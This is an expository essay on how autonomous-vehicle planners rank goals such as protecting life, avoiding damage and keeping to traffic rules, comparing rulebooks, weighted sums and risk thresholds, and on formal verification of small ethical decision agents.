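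This lets the law set some priorities and manufacturers set the rest. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, the mathematician Konstantin Slutsky describes a law that puts "avoid harming humans or property" at the top and leaves manufacturers to decide whether staying in lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. In a February 2026 paper on rulebooks in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, Slutsky, Wongpiromsarn and Emilio Frazzoli proved that any rulebook can be extended to a total order that preserves every preference in the original. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) restates this result. The best trajectory under the completed order is also optimal under the original, because any trajectory that beat it under the original would also beat it under the completed order. The *Transactions* paper also shows that rulebooks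 generalise both planning with temporal logic and planning by minimising a cost, so a regulator need not choose between the two approaches.

Under these definitions, if "protect life" ranks strictly above every other rule, every optimal trajectory has the lowest available life score. Any trajectory with a lower life score would be better, however badly it did on the other rules. A regulator who fixes only the top rule therefore gets this guarantee whatever lower-ranked rules the manufacturer adds, provided that the planner finds an optimal trajectory and the life score measures what the regulator meant.

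Real rulebooks are longer than these examples. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including "do not scare farm animals". They considered it settled only that human safety comes first. They thought the other priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by public regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

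### Turning a ranking into one number

Most planning software minimises a single number, so engineers would like to convert a ranking of goals into one. In the earlier example, there is a pedestrian at fifteen metres and empty parked cars line the kerb. If life, collision and damage are each scored on an invented whole-number scale from 0 to 4, braking in lane scores (3,1,0) and swerving into a parked car scores (0,1,4).

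| Action | Life | Collision | Damage | Sum with weights 1, 1, 1 | Sum with weights 25, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| Swerve into parked car | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

With equal weights the planner hits the pedestrian, because that trajectory totals 4 and swerving totals 5. With weights of 25, 5 and 1 it swerves. These weights reproduce the ranking for every possible pair of outcomes on these scales, because the two lower goals together add at most 5 × 4 + 4 = 24, which is less than the 25 added by one point on life. The three scores work like the digits of a base-five number, where 014 is smaller than 310 because its first digit is smaller.

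The weights fail if a score can exceed its scale. Suppose the damage score counts wrecked cars and has no upper limit. Breaking a cyclist's leg, scored (1,1,0), then has a weighted total of 30, while wrecking thirty cars, scored (0,1,30), has a total of 35, so the planner chooses to break the leg. The weights also fail if the life score can take half points, because half a point adds only 12.5 to the total and the lower goals can add up to 24. In general, the top weight times the smallest possible difference in the life score must exceed the largest possible weighted total of the lower goals. As that smallest difference shrinks towards zero, the required weight grows without limit.

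When a goal is scored on a continuous scale, no weighted sum or other formula can capture the priority ordering in a single number. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954 for lexicographic preferences, which are orderings of this kind. Let the life score be any number from 0 to 1 and let damage be either 0 or 1, with lower scores better for both. Suppose a function $h$ gives every better outcome a lower number. For each life score $t$, the outcome without damage is better, so $h(t,0) < h(t,1)$, which leaves a gap between the two values. For any lower life score $s$, the outcome $(s,1)$ is better than $(t,0)$, so the gap for $s$ ends before the gap for $t$ begins. Each gap contains a fraction of two whole numbers, and because the gaps don't overlap, every life score has a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so $h$ can't exist.

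*Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives Debreu's general criterion, under which a total ranking of outcomes has a single-number representation exactly when some countable set of outcomes is dense enough in it to separate the others. Whole-number scores always pass, because there are only countably many of them. Even the unlimited count of wrecked cars has a formula that works with a whole-number life score:

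$$\text{life} + \frac{\text{damage}}{\text{damage}+1}$$

The second term is always less than 1, so no number of cars outweighs one point on life. Each additional car counts for less than the one before, so the formula is not a weighted sum.

The theorem does not strictly apply to computers, because they store only finitely many numbers. But packing three 64-bit scores into one number takes up to 192 bits, and *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) notes that exact single-number versions lack the regularity that standard solvers require. The paper's method uses weights that approach the ranking in the limit.

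A strict ranking is not irrational just because no single number can represent it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) recounts Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences between gambles correspond to lists of numbers, compared from the first entry down, if they meet all the usual axioms of expected utility except continuity. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is acceptable in exchange for some gain. Anyone who ranks life strictly first has to reject continuity.

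### When a negligible difference decides

A strict ranking on continuous scores also has a practical defect, because the lower goals count only when the top scores tie exactly, which almost never happens. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two trajectories that score (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower is better. The first wins because it is better by 0.001 on the top goal, a difference that may be smaller than the sensor error, even though it is worse by 98 on the next.

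A repair that ignores small differences can bring the cycles back. Suppose life scores less than 1 apart count as tied, and three trajectories score (0, 3), (0.8, 2) and (1.6, 1) for life and damage, where lower is better. The second beats the first, because their life scores tie and it does less damage. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third, because its life score is 1.6 lower.

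Fixed bands avoid this. Halder and colleagues sort each violation score into one of a few intervals and treat scores in the same interval as equal. They suggest that driving 0.5 or 1 km/h over a speed limit might count as the same, while 10 km/h over is significantly more severe. Since the banded scores are whole numbers with an upper limit, the planner can combine them into one number, as in the base-five example, and an ordinary solver can minimise it.

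Banding lets an outcome that is slightly worse on the top goal rank above another in the same band if it does better on lower goals. A tiny difference that crosses the boundary between two bands still overrides all the lower goals. This hardly matters for most goals. But if the score for protecting life is banded, repair costs can decide between two outcomes that differ in injury but fall in the same band, so choosing the width of that band is not an engineering decision.

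Wongpiromsarn sets a single threshold for each rule and treats all trajectories that score below it as equally acceptable under that rule. This stops the planner from endlessly improving its score on the top-ranked rule to the detriment of all the others. Above the threshold, even the smallest difference in a rule's score again decides between trajectories, regardless of how they score on lower-ranked rules.

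### Weights, constraints and rulebooks

Weighted sums suit goals that people want to trade against each other. A passenger may accept slightly harder braking to arrive five minutes earlier but not to arrive five seconds earlier. A weight expresses this directly, whereas a strict ranking of comfort and punctuality would get one of the two cases wrong. Weighted sums are also faster, because an exact method for $L$ ranked levels has to solve $L+1$ optimisation problems in sequence, 10 to 100 times a second, while a weighted sum requires only one each time.

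According to Iowa State University's account, Wongpiromsarn objects that weights make safety one more factor to trade off, and that the single score hides the result of the trade-off. The second objection is only partly right, because a manufacturer could publish its weights. But a reader who saw weights of 25, 5 and 1 would also need to know the scale of every score to learn that thirty wrecked cars outweigh a broken leg.

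*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), by Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at the truck developer Torc Robotics, gives the best technical defence of weights. Engineers usually separate the levels by large ratios such as 100:10:1, but ratios that large can be unnecessary for any one decision. In the pedestrian example, the planner swerves as soon as the weight on life exceeds four thirds of the weight on damage.

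Hajieghrary and colleagues prove exactly when a weighted sum and a ranking give the same solution in convex problems, where any blend of two permitted trajectories is also permitted and the scores are bowl-shaped. If every achievable combination of scores is plotted as a point, the weights define a family of parallel flat surfaces, each joining points with the same weighted total. The weighted sum gives the ranking's solution exactly when one of these surfaces touches the plotted set at that solution without cutting into the set. On recorded driving logs, the weights that met this condition were nearly equal across levels in nine of eleven types of scenario. However, no single set of weights stayed valid through a drive, and the median set that matched the ranking at one sample no longer matched it at the next.

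The shape of the penalty matters as well. Suppose a car gains progress by creeping $z$ metres past a stop line, and the planner minimises one of these two totals:

$$-z + w\max(z,0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad -z + w\max(z,0)^2$$

With the plain penalty, any weight above 1 keeps the car exactly at the line. With the squared penalty, the minimum is at $z = 1/(2w)$, so the car always stops past the line, by 5 mm at a weight of 100. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove more generally that if crossing a limit would improve the lower goals, no finite weight on a squared penalty enforces that limit exactly. An overrun of 5 mm is harmless, but the planner has still compromised a higher goal to improve a lower one, which a strict guarantee of priority rules out.

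**Hard and soft constraints** separate what the planner must never do from what it should minimise. Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes interpreted this design philosophically in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), treating duties as constraints and consequences as costs. The planner considers only trajectories that respect every duty, so it cannot break one to save time. This works well for limits the car can always respect, such as the maximum steering angle.

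A hard constraint works badly for "never hit a person". If a pedestrian steps out fifteen metres ahead and there is no room to steer around them, no trajectory satisfies the constraint. The optimiser then finds no solution, but the car still has to act. Engineers commonly let the planner violate the constraint for a large penalty, but this turns the duty into a heavily weighted cost, with the difficulties of weights. Constraints also don't specify which duty takes priority when two conflict.

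**Rulebooks** work best where constraints fail, when the top goal cannot be met and the car must choose the least bad violation. They can also include the other two methods. A yes-or-no rule at the top acts as a hard constraint whenever some trajectory satisfies it, and rules of equal rank can be combined in a weighted sum. Wongpiromsarn describes an ordinary weighted planner as a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank.

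A rulebook also lets crash investigators ask which rule justified the vehicle's choice over a given alternative. Wongpiromsarn proves that any alternative that does better than the optimal trajectory on one rule must do worse on another rule that ranks no lower. If the manufacturer cannot name such a rule, the planner did not follow its rulebook. Suppose the owner of the parked car asks why the vehicle did not brake in its lane. The manufacturer can point to the life score, which is at least as important as avoiding damage and on which braking scored worse.

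Strict ranking requires extra computation, is sensitive to small differences, and can leave incomparable optima that somebody still has to choose between. A designer can limit all three problems by using few strict ranks. The best candidates for these are the priorities that law has already fixed, while comfort, progress and other goals that nobody regards as absolute can be given weights.

### Ethical choices inside the score

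Even after the ranking of goals is agreed, someone must choose how to score violations, and the scores can change what the car does as much as the ranking can. Censi and colleagues show this with a speed limit of 45 km/h. If any speeding scores 1 and none scores 0, a car that must speed gets the same score however much it speeds. Two better scores are the time spent above the limit and that time multiplied by the largest excess. Ten seconds above the limit, at up to 50 km/h, scores 10 on the first and 50 on the second. Four seconds at up to 70 km/h scores 4 and 100, so it is the smaller violation on the first score and the larger on the second.

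One proposed measure of harm in collisions with people is the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. But because a person is much lighter than a car, the person ends up moving at roughly the car's speed $v$ and receives energy of about $\tfrac12 mv^2$, where $m$ is the person's mass. At 8 m/s, an 80 kg adult receives 2,560 joules and a 30 kg child receives 960. If the car must hit one of them at that speed, a planner that minimises transferred energy will therefore hit the child.

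Nobody would have programmed that preference deliberately, and it comes close to the weighting by personal characteristics that German and EU law forbid. The ban amounts to requiring that the score stay the same when a child replaces the adult in an otherwise identical trajectory. Impact speed meets this condition, but transferred energy does not. A score based on expected injury fails it in the opposite direction because the same impact does more harm to a frail person, though many people would think that difference should count.

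The choice of score also determines how the car weighs one person against several, a question on which the German commission could not agree. Two scores can both fit the words "protect life first" and still lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the car can hit either one adult at 8 m/s or two adults at 6 m/s. The single adult would receive 2,560 joules, and the two would receive 1,440 joules each, or 2,880 together. The car hits the single person if the score adds up the energy, but hits the two if the score takes the worst impact on any individual.

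Designers can also build fault into the rules below the headline goals. Censi and colleagues tested nuTonomy's planner on a scene in which two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. With a single collision rule, scored by speed at impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path left more room to brake. They then split the rule in two, ranking the avoidance of collisions that would be the car's fault above the avoidance of collisions caused by others. Under these rules, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which made the impact faster but kept the car from being at fault. If there were people in those vehicles, this choice would be hard to reconcile with a law that puts life first.

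## Ranked goals when outcomes are uncertain

The rulebook comparisons so far assumed that the planner knows how each path ends, for example that one hits the pedestrian and the other a parked car. On the road a planner has only probabilities, and almost any movement of a car has a nonzero probability of killing someone.

### Two speeds

Suppose a car has to cross a city, a trip of 10 km, and can hold one of two speeds. The risks are invented.

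| Speed | Trip time | Chance that the trip kills someone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 minutes | 20 in a billion |
| 40 km/h | 15 minutes | 12 in a billion |

If "protect life" ranks strictly above punctuality, and the planner scores each goal by its expected violation, the car drives at 40 km/h rather than at a faster, riskier speed. If 30 km/h is safer still, it drives at 30. As long as slowing down reduces the risk, the same rule lowers the speed further, until the car crawls or, as in Goodall's example, never leaves the driveway.

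The slower trip saves one life per 125 million trips and adds about 700 years to passengers' total travel time over those trips. Some people would accept that delay to save a life and others wouldn't, but a vehicle following a strict ranking would take the slower trip even if the delay were a million times longer.

An infinite penalty for death makes all nonzero risks of death equally bad. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but may themselves kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. Infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected penalty and the doctor may pick any of them. A car built this way would be indifferent between passing a school at 40 km/h and at 140 km/h. Keeping separate scores and comparing them in order, as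 a rulebook does, removes this indifference, but the car would still slow to a crawl to reduce even a tiny risk of death.

### The case against absolute priorities

Moral philosophers encountered this problem in theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) described a skier who is about to cause several deaths, perhaps on purpose. They asked how sure a rescuer must be that the skier means harm before shooting him, if killing him is absolutely wrong when he does not.

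Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to any theory in which one consideration outweighs every quantity of another. Such a theory has three ways to treat an act that might violate the higher consideration:

- **Zero tolerance** forbids the act if the probability is above zero. Almost every act has some chance of doing almost anything, so the car stays parked.
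- **Maximal tolerance** applies the priority only when the violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority never affects a decision.
- **A threshold** applies the priority only when the probability exceeds some value $t$.

A risk threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Let the threshold $t$ be one in a million, and suppose a car can overtake twice on a trip, each time with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The risk of each manoeuvre is below the threshold whether or not the car performs the other, but their combined risk is about 1.8 in a million, which is above it. This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

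A defender can reply that the threshold should apply to whole sequences of acts, so that the first overtaking manoeuvre uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer answers that even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk of punishing someone innocent over millions of trials would almost certainly be far above the threshold, so the rule would prohibit the whole justice system.

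The same arithmetic applies to a fleet making a billion trips. If each trip carries a risk of one in a billion, a thousandth of the one-in-a-million limit, the expected number of deaths is one and the chance of at least one is 63%. To keep the fleet-wide chance of any death below one in a million, the risk per trip could be only about 1 in 10¹⁵, one twenty-millionth of the risk of the 50 km/h trip.

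It also matters whose acts count towards the total. Huemer points out that if each agent has a separate allowance, a jury that has already convicted a defendant whose guilt was in doubt needs stronger evidence to convict the next. By the same logic, a company with a million cars would have to make them drive more cautiously on the same street than a start-up with fifty cars, and it could relax this requirement by splitting into smaller companies.

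Limiting the risk to each individual avoids some of this, but it does not account for how many people die. A limit of one in a million per person per year would permit a fleet that kills 50 people a year if the risk is spread evenly over 100 million residents, but would forbid a route that exposes one crossing guard to a two-in-a-million risk and everyone else to none. In Huemer's example, where the limit is 10%, a soldier may not take a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person but may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random.

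Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm. This rule would let the car drive, since nobody intends a traffic death, but it would also let a planner protect the car's paint with a manoeuvre that injures a pedestrian, as long as the injury was a side effect.

Huemer himself recommends giving up infinite priority. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight $W$, a violation with probability $p$ has the weight $pW$. A planner that weights violations this way is again using the weighted sum.

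### Replies from defenders of priority

Lee-Stronach (2018) defends rankings in *Morality Under Risk* with the example of an official who must decide whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death. Raising the limit carries a 0.1% chance of an outcome that scores −1000 on public safety. Keeping it carries a 45% chance of an outcome that scores −2, because people grow complacent around slower cars. The expected safety score is −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so under a strict ranking she should keep the limit, however much passengers would gain from raising it.

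Lee-Stronach's remedy is to ignore any possibility that is too improbable compared with the most likely one. The example sets the cutoff at odds of 1 to 99. This excludes the 0.1% possibility of a catastrophe, so the official raises the limit, even though that option has the worse expected result for safety.

The practical justification for a rule of ignoring remote possibilities is that people have little time and judge evidence imperfectly, so the rule may serve safety best overall. Lee-Stronach concedes that more capable agents might not need it. A computer can calculate with a probability of one in a billion as easily as with one in ten, though it may estimate the smaller probability badly.

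Lee-Stronach replies to the problem of pairs that the contradiction comes from an ambiguous description. The official has to decide whether she cares about the risk to particular groups or the chance that anybody dies. Her choice restores consistency by leaving her with one decision problem and one answer, but the answer for a fleet still depends heavily on which description she picks.

Martin Smith also objects to ignoring small risks because anyone can make a risk small by dividing it. Suppose the planner ignores outcomes with a probability below 10 in a billion. It would count a 12-in-a-billion chance of a death, but ignore the same risk if it were described as a 6-in-a-billion chance of a pedestrian's death and a 6-in-a-billion chance of a passenger's. Odds-based thresholds have the same weakness. Smith would instead ignore an outcome only if it is abnormal, meaning that it would need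 special explanation. A wheel falling off a recently serviced car would need special explanation, but a child running out near a school would need much less, even if the planner considered each short stretch of the street separately. Dividing a risk would therefore no longer hide it, but a fleet operator has to add up risks over many trips, and degrees of abnormality don't add up the way probabilities do.

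*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility theory. In Martin Smith's summary, each additional lesser harm adds less weight. One headache counts as 1, two as 1½, three as 1¾, and the total never reaches 2, the weight of a death. No number of headaches therefore outweighs a certain death, but a few can outweigh a small chance of death.

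Under this approach, no amount of time saved for the car's passengers is worth a life, but saving three minutes may be worth an extra 8-in-a-billion risk of death. Lee-Stronach accepts that the approach forbids trading lives for lesser goods but permits risking lives for them. Smith objects that it values people's wellbeing unequally, since the millionth headache counts for almost nothing.

The aggregation problem returns when the ranking applies to a fleet. If the time saved on earlier trips counts, further minutes soon have almost no value and every later car should drive very slowly. If earlier savings are ignored, every car drives at 50. Over a billion trips, that causes eight more deaths than driving at 40, even though the time saved was never supposed to outweigh even one death. Lee-Stronach recognises the same difficulty in a charity example, where the best use of a second donation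 depends on whether the donor counts the first.

### Risk-aware rulebooks

In March 2026 Wongpiromsarn adapted rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. Each possible trajectory of the car produces a range of violation scores for every rule, depending on what other people do. Their behaviour may itself depend on the trajectory, since a pedestrian may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross. The designer gives each rule $r$ a risk measure $\rho_r$, which condenses that range into one number, and a threshold $\gamma_r$. The rulebook then compares trajectories $\tau$ by their excess risk:

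$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}$$

The choice of risk measure can matter as much as the threshold. Take an invented manoeuvre with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 95% | 0 |
| Slow impact | 4% | 10 |
| Fast impact | 1% | 100 |

Four common measures give very different numbers for it:

| Risk measure | Meaning | Result |
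|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average score, weighted by probability | 1.4 |
| Worst case | Highest possible score | 100 |
| Value at risk at 95% | Lowest score that the outcome stays at or below with at least 95% probability | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk at 95% | Average score over the worst 5% of cases | 28 |

If the fast impact scored 1,000, value at risk would still be 0, because it does not depend on how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. Conditional value at risk would rise to 208.

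In Wongpiromsarn's driving example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. In the model, the probability that a pedestrian steps out is 0.1% if the car doesn't slow, 1% if it slows at up to 3 m/s², and 2% if it brakes harder. Avoiding pedestrians ranks highest and is scored by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

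| Plan | Chance that someone steps out | Score if they do | Expected score | Lower rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Flow |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | Flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move over 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently reduces the worst case, but here it raises the expected score almost eightfold because ten times as many people step out.

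Under value at risk at 99.9% with a threshold of zero, the car keeps its speed, thereby accepting a collision probability of up to 0.1%. At any stricter level, it must move over if the lane rule allows a one-metre departure, and brake hard otherwise. With the worst-case measure and a threshold between 175 and 225, it slows gently, provided the lane rule does not allow that departure. Three of the four plans can therefore be chosen without changing the ranking, and the fourth can be too if the lane threshold changes. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is best in general.

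The result is also sensitive to the forecast. If the chance of someone stepping out regardless were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, keeping speed would have a value at risk of 225 at the 99.9% level, and the car would have to brake or move over. That probability would be very hard to measure so precisely for a particular group on a particular pavement. The four rules also leave out collisions with other vehicles, although the example was inspired by a crash in Romania in which a Tesla swerved around a fallen person and hit an oncoming car.

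Wongpiromsarn proves that excess risks form a valid rulebook over the car's trajectories, so preferences still cannot form a cycle. If some trajectory stays within every threshold, the optimal trajectories are exactly those that do.

Another theorem applies when, after a crash, somebody identifies a different trajectory that would have scored better under some rule in those circumstances. If the car's choice was optimal, at least one of three things holds: such circumstances had zero probability, the car's risk under that rule was within its threshold, or the alternative had a possible disadvantage under a rule of no lower priority. The theorem requires a measure that rises whenever any possible outcome gets worse. Expected value meets that condition, but the other three measures don't, because each disregards some outcomes.

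Earlier planning algorithms for rulebooks carry over to uncertain outcomes only for expected values of scores that add up along a trajectory. In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn published an algorithm for other measures and tested it in a highway-merging simulation.

Planners can also do without thresholds. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) compares policies by their probability of reaching each level of outcome or better. Driving at 40 is more likely to avoid a death, but driving at 50 is more likely to avoid both a death and a late arrival, so the method leaves the choice between them open and does not oblige the car to crawl.

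### Rescue or replacement?

In the two-speed example, if the limit is 15 expected deaths per billion trips, the 50 km/h trip exceeds it and the 40 km/h trip does not, so 40 km/h ranks higher. But if driving at 44 km/h carries a risk of 14.9 expected deaths per billion trips, it is also within the limit, and it is faster, so it ranks above 40 km/h. The planner will therefore use nearly all of the permitted risk whenever doing so improves a lower-ranked goal.

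On one reading, the limit preserves the ranking, because no amount of saved time can justify exceeding it, whereas in a weighted sum enough saved time could. When a pedestrian steps out fifteen metres ahead, every option is likely to be far above the limit, and the planner must then minimise the risk to life regardless of damage to the vehicle. The limit also defines how small a risk must be before lower goals count, which a guarantee of priority needs to be usable.

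On the other reading, the limit replaces the ranking with a trade-off made in advance. Nobody can justify a limit of 15 in a billion rather than 12 without mentioning the drawbacks of the extra caution. A regulator who raises it from 15 to 20 allows the faster trip and accepts one more death for every 700 years of passengers' time saved. Below the limit, the ranking even reverses, because a slightly smoother ride takes priority over halving the risk of death. A designer can add the remaining risk to life as the last rule in the rulebook, but it would then only break ties.

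Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that ranked utilities permit cycles, cause paralysis or allow the smallest possible difference in value to have extreme consequences. Risk-aware rulebooks rule out cycles, and a generous threshold prevents paralysis, but negligible differences can still decide the ranking. For example, an option with a risk of 15.1 in a billion still ranks below one with a risk of 15.0 in a billion.

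Each reading is right about a different part of driving. The ranking determines what the car does in an emergency, while the threshold determines what it does in ordinary traffic, where it spends nearly all its time. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore made the trade-off for ordinary traffic. If the threshold is public, this is still better than leaving the trade-off to weights hidden in software.

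The number means little without a unit, however. A planner that decides ten times a second makes 7,200 decisions on a 12-minute trip. A limit of one in a billion per decision could allow a total risk of up to 7.2 in a million, 360 times the risk of the 50 km/h trip. A limit per trip avoids this, but a car that has just passed a crowded bus stop would have less allowance left for the next one, so it would treat two pedestrians in identical situations differently.

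A limit on expected deaths per kilometre or per hour, the form of the EU's indicative figure, avoids the problem of pairs, because any number of trips that each stay below the rate also stay below it together. But setting a rate limit means accepting that a large enough fleet will kill people. And if the manufacturer may average the rate over all driving, quiet motorway kilometres can offset a risky pass outside a school.

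## Proofs about the decision program

A ranking of goals protects people only if the vehicle's software follows it, including in situations that no engineer thought to test. Researchers have proved that a few small decision programs do so. The proofs cover only how a program chooses among plans, not the sensors that supply its information, the planner that generates the options or the brakes that carry out the choice.

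### Checking every case

If a model checker finds that a property holds in every state a program can reach, the check amounts to a proof. If the property fails somewhere, the tool returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, gives the example of an agent with two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow a path if you believe there is one. The checker tries all four combinations of these yes-or-no beliefs. Suppose the property is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. If it believes there is both an obstacle and a path, both rules apply, and the agent may follow the path unless the programmer has ranked the rules. The checker would report that combination, but a tester who tried an obstacle on one run and a path on the next would miss it.

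Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, so twenty beliefs produce about a million and forty produce about a trillion. Exhaustive checks of this kind therefore suit small programs.

The programs in these studies are agents built from beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement, such as "the brakes have failed", which may be false. A plan lists the event that triggers it, the beliefs that must be present and the actions to take. The agent makes the high-level decisions, and conventional control software steers the vehicle.

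This structure lets an engineer write a property such as "if the agent believes X, it chooses Y" and lets the checker look up both the belief and the choice. A neural network that turns camera images into steering commands usually has no stored statement of either. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, note that proofs about explicit rules can draw on a long history of program verification. Proofs about purely learned behaviour yield probabilities that rest on strong assumptions, and may not yet be possible. The ordinary tools still work if a system learns its ranking but stores it as explicit rules.

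### An aircraft with no good options

The best-known proof about ranked goals concerns an unmanned aircraft. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave an agent a ranking of goals, which they call an ethical policy, and proved that the agent follows it. They had tried out the design in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013).

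The policy is a finite list of goals in a total order that allows ties. The general version puts people first, then animals, then the aircraft, then other property. Each phase of flight has its own concrete version, because moving ten metres left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air.

The agent's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, aviation's traffic law. The agent uses the ranking only when no ordinary plan applies or when one it has tried isn't working. An external planner then supplies new plans and labels each with the goals it may violate. The 2013 prototype used hand-written stand-ins for this planner, covering three scenarios.

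Goals are ranked by number, with higher numbers for graver violations. When every plan violates some goal, the agent compares plans from the gravest rank down and chooses the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where they differ. In one scenario, an aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

| Landing site | Goals at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
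| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rules out the first field because of the people. The other two sites rank equally on infrastructure, but the field with power lines also puts objects on the ground at risk, so the aircraft lands on the road.

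This is a rulebook in which every violation score is either 0 or 1, so a field with one person in it has the same label as a field with fifty. The labels also leave out probability, so someone has to choose a threshold for how likely a collision must be before the planner reports it. Risk-aware rulebooks raise the same threshold problem. Here the threshold is set in the planner, outside the proof.

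Dennis describes three ways the team varied the situation during the checks. In the first, the plans had no content, and the checker went through every combination of violated goals to confirm that the agent always picked the least unethical plan. In the second, the plans had fixed consequences but might be unavailable. With four possible landing sites, that makes 16 combinations, and the aircraft landed on a public road only if no empty field was available. In the third, the checker varied whether each plan succeeded.

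In the 2013 version of this last check, another aircraft approached head-on and could appear or disappear at any point. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, one for each goal. The property for the most serious goal is that, at all times, if the agent believes that its chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, it believes that every plan it hasn't yet tried risks this too. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. That is a very small model, and the paper left open how well the approach scales.

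### A car that protects its own bodywork

*Verifiable Machine Ethics* covers aircraft and robots. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio, Alves and Fisher did a similar check on a simulated taxi that moves on a grid. For the proof about unavoidable collisions, they gave the taxi one ride and placed three obstacles around it. The simulation rates the damage from hitting each obstacle as low, moderate or high, and the checker covered every possible rating. Even this small setup produced 25,465 states.

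The temporal-logic formula expresses the program's preference for low over moderate damage in terms of beliefs and goals. Whenever the taxi comes to believe that a collision is unavoidable and that some obstacle would cause low damage, it eventually adopts the goal of hitting such an obstacle. The second half of the formula applies the same rule to moderate-damage obstacles when no low-damage obstacle is available.

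"Damage" means physical damage to the taxi. The obstacles in the simulation never move and none of them is a person, so the ranking harms nobody there. On a street it would be unacceptable, because a pedestrian does less damage to a car than a concrete wall does. A program with this verified property would steer into the pedestrian rather than the wall, and the proof would still be correct. The German commission's rule 7 requires the opposite. It would be easy to rewrite the program to rank injuries to people above damage to the car, but hard to estimate those injuries from sensor data.

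### Later work

Researchers have since verified other small agents, though none is close to a complete car. Dennis and Fisher describe a 2019 study of a robot that intercepts people walking towards danger. The study used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test ranking: protect humans, then obey them, then protect yourself. The checker confirmed that if the robot chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second.

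For cars, the work has moved towards traffic law. In *A double level model checking approach*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher formalised three British rules for road junctions. They checked the design with one tool and the agent program with another. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, they then proposed adding an ethical agent based on the German commission's rules. The agent scores an outcome 10 if road users are safe, 10 if passengers are safe, 9 if the car obeys traffic rules, and −1 or −2 for minor damage. If a pedestrian hurries across against a green light, braking scores 10 and driving on scores 9, so the car brakes. If another car is close behind, both plans score 10 and the system hands control to a human, which a robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat cannot do. They left the verification of this agent to future work.

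In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) applied model checking to actions classified as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Their case study was again an unmanned aircraft. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites the 2016 proof as evidence that verification can show an agent picks the most ethical plan under a given policy. It proposes applying such checks throughout an AI system's development.

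### Beliefs and the world

The 2016 proof shows that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". For a vehicle, this guarantees that the program follows the priority ordering relative to what it believes, so the vehicle can be in a collision without violating the guarantee.

Suppose that a person in a dark coat is lying in the road at night, and the perception system labels the shape as a bin bag. The car is too close to stop, and its planner produces two plans: drive over the bag, or swerve into a parked van. According to the program's beliefs, swerving would violate the goals of avoiding collisions and damage, while driving on would violate no goals, so the car drives on and hits the person.

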